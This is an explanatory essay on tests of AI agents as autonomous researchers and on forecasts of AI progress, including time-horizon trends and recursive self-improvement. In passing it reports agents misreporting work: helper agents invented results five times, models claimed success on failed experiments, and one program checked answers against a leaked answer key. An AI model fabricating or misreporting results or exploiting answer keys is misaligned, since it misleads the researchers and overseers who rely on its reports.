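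How an agent weighs evidence matters most when its results are slow or expensive to check independently, because its process is then most of the evidence people have. If someone can easily check the result, a bad process mainly wastes effort. Robin's eye drug may take years to test in patients, and until then the case for it depends on whether the laboratory experiments ruled out other explanations. An agent that keeps contradicted hypotheses could lead a laboratory into a long and expensive trial of the wrong drug.

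Ríos-García and colleagues therefore want developers to train models on the quality of their reasoning as well as their answers. But a model rewarded for writing good updates may learn to write ones that merely sound convincing. Rewarding predictions might be safer. Before each test, the agent would state how likely it thought each outcome was, and developers would score only those probabilities, using the same log loss as in pretraining. Suppose an agent still gave silver 90% after the ammonia test. It would then give a yellow solid with chromate a probability of about 10%, and if the solid formed, its loss would be 2.3. An agent that had moved 89% of its belief to lead would have a loss of only about 0.12.

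## Can agents carry out a whole research project?

A whole research project requires someone to choose the question, decide what data would answer it, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether the result is worth publishing. Researchers call this judgment *research taste*. Without it, an agent could weigh every result correctly and still spend months on a question that nobody needed answered. Most attempts to hand whole projects to AI have been in machine learning, where an agent needs no laboratory.

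### How the AI Scientist works

The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the first version of its AI Scientist in 2024. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the improved version. A person names an area of machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a reason to pursue it and a plan for experiments. The system then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

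Next, it writes code and improves it by trying many variations and building on the best. This search has four fixed stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the planned experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. The model takes notes after each experiment. It uses the notes and its graphs to fill in a conference template section by section, and searches for papers to cite in 20 rounds.

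Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared it with human reviewers at NeurIPS, a similar conference that once had two committees judge the same papers. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen the decisions in training, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as the humans'. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, and here it hides a large difference.

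| Type of mistake | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |

Suppose a system writes 100 papers and a conference would accept ten of them. The automated reviewer would pass about eight of those ten, but also 47 of the other 90, so the conference would accept only about 15% of the papers the reviewer passed. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), an earlier project, automated reviewers gave agents' papers an average of about 6.1 out of 10, and human reviewers gave them about 3.8. A lenient reviewer can still detect a trend, so Yamada and colleagues may be right that newer models write better papers, but the automated reviewer's scores are weak evidence that those papers are close to publishable.

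### One paper out of three

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop on disappointing results in deep learning, with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were by AI, but not which. Two of the system's papers fell short of the average score needed for acceptance, but the third exceeded it, with scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted that paper, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper.

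The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of ordinary quality would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance and a 22% chance of no more than one. One acceptance in three is therefore slightly worse than expected of ordinary submissions, though three papers are too few to be sure.

The test showed for the first time that a program could get from a broad theme to an acceptable workshop paper without anyone editing the code or the text. It showed much less about the program's judgment, because people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues reply, correctly, that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others at a higher total cost. But deciding which papers are worth submitting is part of a scientist's job. The researchers thought that none of the three was good enough for the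 main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

### Four attempts, one finished paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tested how far models could get with less supporting software. They gave six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro separate jobs, such as proposing ideas, planning experiments and judging results, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. The system generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra chose four of these ideas after asking those papers' authors for their opinions.

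| Idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Programs that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | The model kept going back to an abandoned software library, and twice wrote a simplified prototype in place of the proposed method |
| Planning by tree search in a world model that allows for chance | Training was so slow that the model replaced the tree search with a standard method, and the test was so easy that the new method and its rival both scored perfectly |
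| A world model that learns to preserve what an image-reading AI notices, not every pixel | An error in the comparison method led to one simplification after another, and the plan used fixed data for a method that has to collect its own |
| Detecting attempts to trick a chatbot by measuring how much its answers vary in meaning | The system finished a paper explaining why this detector fails |

The finished paper got into Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still helped by noticing meaningless output that the system had missed and toning down the paper's claims.

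Newer models may not keep using an old library, but some of the other mistakes were failures of judgment. In one attempt, the system tested its hypothesis even though its comparison method was performing 95% below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless. The models also tended to report success when an experiment had plainly failed.

The world model that ignores pixels shows what the literature leaves out. A researcher whose work had inspired the idea replied that it was among the first things they had tried, and that such methods can lose fine detail needed for control. The system had called the idea promising when an expert already had reason to doubt it, much like the dead ends that battery laboratories abandon without reporting them.

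### Six days on someone else's question

Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton and its collaborators wanted a stricter test than peer review because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the news reports in August, introduced the "shadow evaluation". An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference.

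They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about building an alarm that detects when a type of network designed for tables of data has become less accurate on new data whose correct answers nobody knows yet. Neither question included a hint about the solution.

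The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. A separate budget covered experiments on rented chips. The agent could search the web, start other agents and request AI reviews of its drafts. People intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, grant the extension and ask for clearer writing.

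The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agent's use of hundreds of hours of chip time without trouble. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the agent found and fixed the cause. Most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors.

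The agent's starting hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas, and it made at least one interesting minor discovery, that training a model to adopt the style of a misbehaving AI did not make the model misbehave more broadly. The researchers found no sign that the agent had cheated. Its helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

It did much worse at deciding what to do with its hypotheses. It planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods for the personality question, but stopped after five hours because the first looked promising. It considered six approaches to the alarm question and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the network's inner workings could beat simpler ones. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a kind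 of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The experiments behind these decisions were small and often used artificial data. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that gives up after one failure will discard a correct hypothesis 70% of the time. With an experiment large enough to have a 90% chance, it would do so only 10% of the time. Because the agent started with its most ambitious ideas, giving up after one failure eliminated those first and left it with the least interesting ones.

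The agent also failed to use good advice. Over fifteen rounds, its own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it needed better data or a fresh start. On both questions, it left more than half of its model budget unspent. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

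Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI reviewers could help train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as reliable.

### Would a better scaffold have helped?

Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, told *Nature*'s news service that the agent had too few guardrails. He thought a stricter scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, would easily have solved some of its problems.

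Kirgis and colleagues had expected this objection. They repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which conditions had changed over time or between places. But its experiments were still too small, and it still contributed nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused. Earlier, the researchers had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single run.

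Lu is probably right about some of the failures. A few lines of code can enforce a page limit or keep an agent working until its time runs out. Better scaffolds can also help an agent choose experiments when it has a score to aim for. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) paired a language model with a statistical model that predicts how well each candidate will score and how uncertain that prediction is. In simulated antibody design, the combined system found candidates with 18% lower binding energy, meaning a tighter fit, than the language model did alone. But the alarm project had no score for whether a paper makes a worthwhile contribution.

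A strict scaffold may also hide a model's lack of judgment without fixing it. The AI Scientist never has to decide when to stop exploring, because its engineers decided that when they designed the four stages. That is a sensible way to build a useful tool, but it makes the system's success weaker evidence of the model's own judgment.

The evaluation has weaknesses that a scaffold would not fix. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found, using ratings from 6,749 scientists, that scientists favor AI ideas that resemble their own. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the team published the reviews so that others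 could check them, and the specific complaints, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, are hard to attribute to bias.

A bigger problem is that nobody gave human experts the same questions, six days and the same budget. The original studies took months and used far more computing power, and a good researcher working that quickly might also have produced a paper that scored 2 out of 6.

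### 936 agents with their own journal

In a much larger experiment, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked as a community and wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check a result by running its code. The preprint describing the experiment has more than 40 authors and came from alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing papers, on November 19, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026).

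The agents turned out to be good at finding errors, including their own. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 posted corrections to their own claims before their studies came out. One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at less than four cents each. When its reviewers went offline, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

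Agents that read only the text of a paper were much less useful. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were almost no help in telling whether the flaw was still there. In another exercise, an agent turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, which could separate the serious objections from the rest. Of 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion.

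The agents were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Claude Opus 4.8 had made much the same mistake with the alarm.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualification. The rigor result comes from a blind comparison of 202 agent studies with similar human preprints. Out of 10, the agents scored about 2 points higher for rigor and 0.4 lower for novelty. Two Gemini models did the scoring from the text alone, a method the rest of the project found unreliable. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

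The evidence on new ideas is stronger. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

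This comparison favors the people, because conferences had already rejected the weaker human papers, often for lack of novelty, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way. The community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which is healthy but may have made agents less likely to invent a fix. Even so, the gaps are very large. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a small test they had built and stopped there, whereas people working on the same questions turned their answers into methods that others could use.

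### Where a model beat the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a much more favorable result by measuring part of research taste. They define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two abilities.

The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which the researchers keep secret so that no model can train on them. In a practice example, the model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one powerful chip. The model receives a score on practice data after each experiment, but its final result depends on hidden data.

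At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts became the standard. To compare a model with that standard, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever did worse and calculate

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach that score}}{\text{hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

If the expert's best score took all 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour result. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

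This multiplier, which measures how quickly a model gets to a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A separate measure of final scores has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Entries could do well without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final AI entries, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' entries contained no new components either, so the tasks reward both people and models for skillful recombination.

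The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### How the findings fit together

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts, and 0.80 when it also wrote its own code. The same model wrote the two papers that scored 2 and 1 out of 6 in the shadow evaluation, so a better model alone cannot explain the difference between the studies, which left different decisions to the agent.

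| Study | Fixed in advance or decided by people | Left to the agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Theme, order of work, choice of papers to submit | Idea, experiments, writing | One of three papers good enough for a workshop |
| Four attempts | Area, final choice of ideas | Hypotheses, plans, code, most of the writing | One of four finished |
| Shadow evaluation | Question, format, deadline | Data, methods, what counts as an answer, when to start again | Two clear rejections |
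| 936 agents | Broad topics, budgets | Specific questions, methods, checking one another | Good checking of code, few new ideas |
| TasteVal | Question, data, score | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

With a score, a researcher knows what counts as success and knows to change the approach when the score stops rising. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide for itself whether a few artificial datasets were convincing and whether six failures meant that the problem was impossible. It handled the technical work well but made these decisions badly. Similarly, the 936 agents did well when running the code gave a definite answer, and badly when they had to say what a result meant or what would be worth building next.

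Jaffe and Sherburn tested this explanation by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both drops are in the direction the explanation predicts, but with only four tasks, neither is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

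Still, people might be able to turn much of AI research into problems with a score and have agents work on those. Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI might speed up its own development this way without ever writing a good paper alone. Models are also getting better at building their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on pieces of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it expected the hidden test to contain. It is unclear how far models can take this, because a good measure of progress is sometimes the main thing a new field lacks.

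### How to test for taste

None of these results shows whether AI can choose good questions. Kapoor told *Nature* that his group had not tested this, and TasteVal does not cover it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below workshop standard, but gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions.

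Researchers should add the missing human group to the shadow evaluation before testing the choice of questions. Outside experts would get the same questions, time and money as the agents. Graders who had not worked on the questions would judge all the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the experts also earned 1s and 2s, the agents' low scores would reflect the difficulty of six-day projects more than the limits of AI.

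To test how well models choose research questions, researchers could ask experienced scientists and AI models to propose questions in the same field on the same day. They would then assign each question at random to a human team or an agent. Two years later, they would count how many projects had led to a finding that outsiders had confirmed and used. If the models' questions led to fewer such findings whoever did the work, the models would lack taste in the ordinary sense. If human teams did as well with the models' questions as with the scientists', but agents did badly with both, the weakness would be in running the project.

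This test would take more than two papers. If 30% of the scientists' questions succeeded and 15% of the models' did, researchers would need about 120 questions from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents carried out half of the 240 projects at $3,000 each and people carried out the other half at about $9,000 each, the total would be roughly $1.4 million, excluding the cost of the agents' chips. The test is affordable in AI research because projects are short. It would be far harder to run in biology, where one project can take years and cost more than $1.4 million.

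## How near-term forecasts are argued, and how past ones have fared

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a year, before a two-year test of research taste could produce results. People who have to plan now must therefore rely on forecasts. Optimists usually extend a trend, argue that AI will speed up its own development, or point out how often AI has surprised experts. Sceptics name an ability that AI lacks, recall past hype, or argue that benchmarks don't measure research.

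### What a time horizon measures

Most trend arguments use a graph from METR that shows models' *time horizons*, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who called the graph the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

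METR pays people with relevant experience to attempt the tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

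METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the code would often be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always completed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

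### From 27 hours to a working month

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the trend would get there after

$$\log_2\frac{167}{27} \times 3.6 = 2.63 \times 3.6 \approx 9.5 \text{ months}$$

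or around the start of September 2027. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, gave three values for different starting years.

| Doubling time | Trend measured | Months to 167 hours | Months to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 8 | 18 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 9.5 | 22 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 11 | 27 |
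| 197 days | Since 2019 | 17 | 40 |

The data are also least certain for the long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, small changes in method matter. The newsletter Natural 20 reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a margin of error that stretched to 98 hours. METR (2026) then fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

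Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. But it doesn't account for the growth since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

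*How to game the METR plot* argues, more radically, that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the fitted curve, because solving one more long task raises the horizon by a large multiple. It also argues that developers train their models on tasks of this kind, which is a fair point. But the first claim is overstated. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, and a trend that the method produced automatically would not have changed so much.

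### What the extrapolation would mean for science

A 167-hour horizon would be evidence about science only if scientific work resembled METR's tasks. These come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained. METR (2026) notes that most projects that take people months involve working with others, and that none of its tasks do. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of the one for software is nearly seven doublings behind, or about two years at the current rate.

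The answers would also have to be checkable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included work that requires judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

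Finally, a 50% success rate would have to be enough. A programmer with good tests can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes. Without such a check, a project that needs three month-long steps in a row would succeed one time in eight. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, today's best models have an 80% horizon of about five hours, and on trend it would reach 167 hours in 18 months.

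### When AI speeds up AI research

Many optimists expect the trend to steepen because AI now helps build its successors. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

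Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified version shows where the short date comes from. Suppose that research took a year to double its speed, and that the next doubling needs the same amount of progress. At twice the speed it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the total approaches two years:

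$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

So the speed would grow without limit in the year after the first doubling. But nobody knows whether each doubling needs the same amount of progress. If each needs $r$ times as much as the one before, the total is

$$\frac{1}{1-\frac{r}{2}} \text{ years}, \quad \text{for } r < 2$$

The process takes four years if $r = 1.5$, but if $r = 2$, every doubling takes a full year and the runaway never happens. One year of data can't distinguish these cases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a reason to expect $r$ to be above 1, since the work that AI does worst will take up more and more of researchers' time. Computing power may also limit research more as other obstacles disappear.

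METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its report, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't examine much of the basis for those conclusions.

### Arguing from past surprises

A week before the Riemann proof, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a proof in 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window, giving a probability of 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

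Optimists conclude that experts keep underestimating AI and that people should shorten their other forecasts too. That is reasonable for similar problems, but it is easy to go too far with different ones. Within days of the announcement, the betting odds rose from 5% to more than 50% that before 2028 someone would settle P versus NP, the largest open question in computer science. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but still called the jump an overreaction. A surprise in mathematics is even weaker grounds for changing forecasts about clinical trials.

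### Naming what AI cannot do

The most confident sceptical forecasts say that language models will never be able to do a particular task. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that everyone knows an object on a table moves if someone pushes the table, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

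$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun said only a major redesign could fix this. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced the following year, often detect a wrong step and go back, and tend to do better when they write more. Their developers changed the training but kept the basic design.

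A missing ability supports the sceptic's case better if the sceptic can explain why more training won't supply it, and if that explanation still holds as models improve. LeCun's argument about errors did not hold up. The argument about undocumented laboratory failures has held up better, because models can't be trained on results that nobody recorded.

Gary Marcus often argues from the nature of exponential growth. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he compares people who extend METR's graph with parents who expect a baby to keep doubling in weight. A baby that doubled every five months would weigh more than a trillion pounds before its sixteenth birthday. Marcus expects shortages of energy or chips, or the difficulty of less formal problems, to end the trend. It must surely end, but the comparison doesn't show whether it will end at 30-hour tasks or 30,000-hour tasks, because nobody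 knows the limits of AI the way pediatricians know how big adults get.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took almost 40 years to come true. Such cases are a good reason to expect an advance later than optimists predict, but most of them give no reason to think it will never happen.

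### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the best current case that benchmarks mislead. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform in their staff's work. Extending METR's trend with general benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI sees in practice and 177 times the one Google sees, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares similar models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

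Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation he chose. METR's own figure from two months later is 27 hours, for 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon is about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Bad requests also make the 80% standard much harder to meet, an objection that Naam discusses. METR removes tasks that turn out to be faulty or confusing, but researchers often ask for things that are vague or can't be done. If 15% of their requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the others.

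Even if the 25-fold gap is real, it might only delay the optimists' dates. Closing it would take 4.6 doublings, or 17 months at METR's rate, if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam thinks it doesn't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower levels of success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a research task without human help.

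| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents finished the longer tasks more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a doubling time of three to five months, close to METR's estimate. Four numbers are limited evidence, but they suggest that both sides may be right, because agents are quickly getting better at sometimes finishing a long task and more slowly at finishing shorter ones reliably. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

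### How dated predictions turned out

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a commentary from June 2025, makes a sceptical prediction that is useful because the author dated it and said what would refute it. He had found no example of a language model producing a new conceptual discovery. He doubted that AI would deliver an indisputable one soon, but thought a first success was most likely in pure mathematics. The table compares this prediction with others.

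| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so "people should stop training radiologists now" | Wrong. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021. |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Not even "GPT-5000" would learn from text that objects move with a table | Wrong by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, 2024 | Fields with checkable answers would gain most | Right so far |
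| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "Three to six months" until AI was writing 90% of code | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| RAND, June 2025 | "For the next several years", a "messy middle ground" in which experts dispute AI's discoveries | Wrong in mathematics within a year, right so far in most laboratory science |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
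| Metaculus, November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | Nine years too late |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in the first half of 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later.

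Simple extrapolation, by contrast, underestimated progress. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about one hour, and METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. That trend would have given about seven hours in November 2026, a quarter of what METR found, though METR changed its tasks in between.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to revise a prediction well. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's measurement of 27 hours is close to her first forecast, but METR used new, harder tasks, and the same models might have exceeded 100 hours on the old ones.

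Whether *AI 2027* is on track or has failed depends on the measure. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher that August. In February 2026 its authors judged that progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Nine months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Yet by Naam's measure, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times too long. These last two findings don't contradict each other, because an AI company could in principle progress 1.7 times as fast with agents that are unreliable on long tasks.

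### Changing the definition afterward

Whether OpenAI met its goal of building an automated research intern can depend heavily on how "intern" is defined. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported the goal in October 2025 without any test for whether OpenAI had met it. In September 2026 OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

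OpenAI published figures that count against the claim. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. The claim is defensible because human interns need help too, but a supervisor would probably worry about an intern who, like OpenAI's system, finished only a third of day-long tasks alone.

Amodei made a similar adjustment in October 2025, when he said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His original statement was not limited to those companies. At about the same time, Google said that AI was writing nearly half of its code.

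Sceptics also change definitions. When a model does what they said it couldn't, some reply that it doesn't really understand what it is doing. This may be true, but if they originally claimed that models would never give the right answer, they were still wrong. RAND's phrase "conceptual discovery" could be redefined in the same way, since critics can always call a result computational or derivative.

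Changing a definition can be a reasonable response to evidence. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue did not have general intelligence, so he was right to conclude that chess was a worse test than he had thought. People can avoid suspicion of evasion by announcing a stricter test early. Demis Hassabis said nine months before the Riemann proof that solving an existing conjecture would not be enough, so nobody can accuse him of making the test stricter in response to the proof.

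### Who benefits from a forecast

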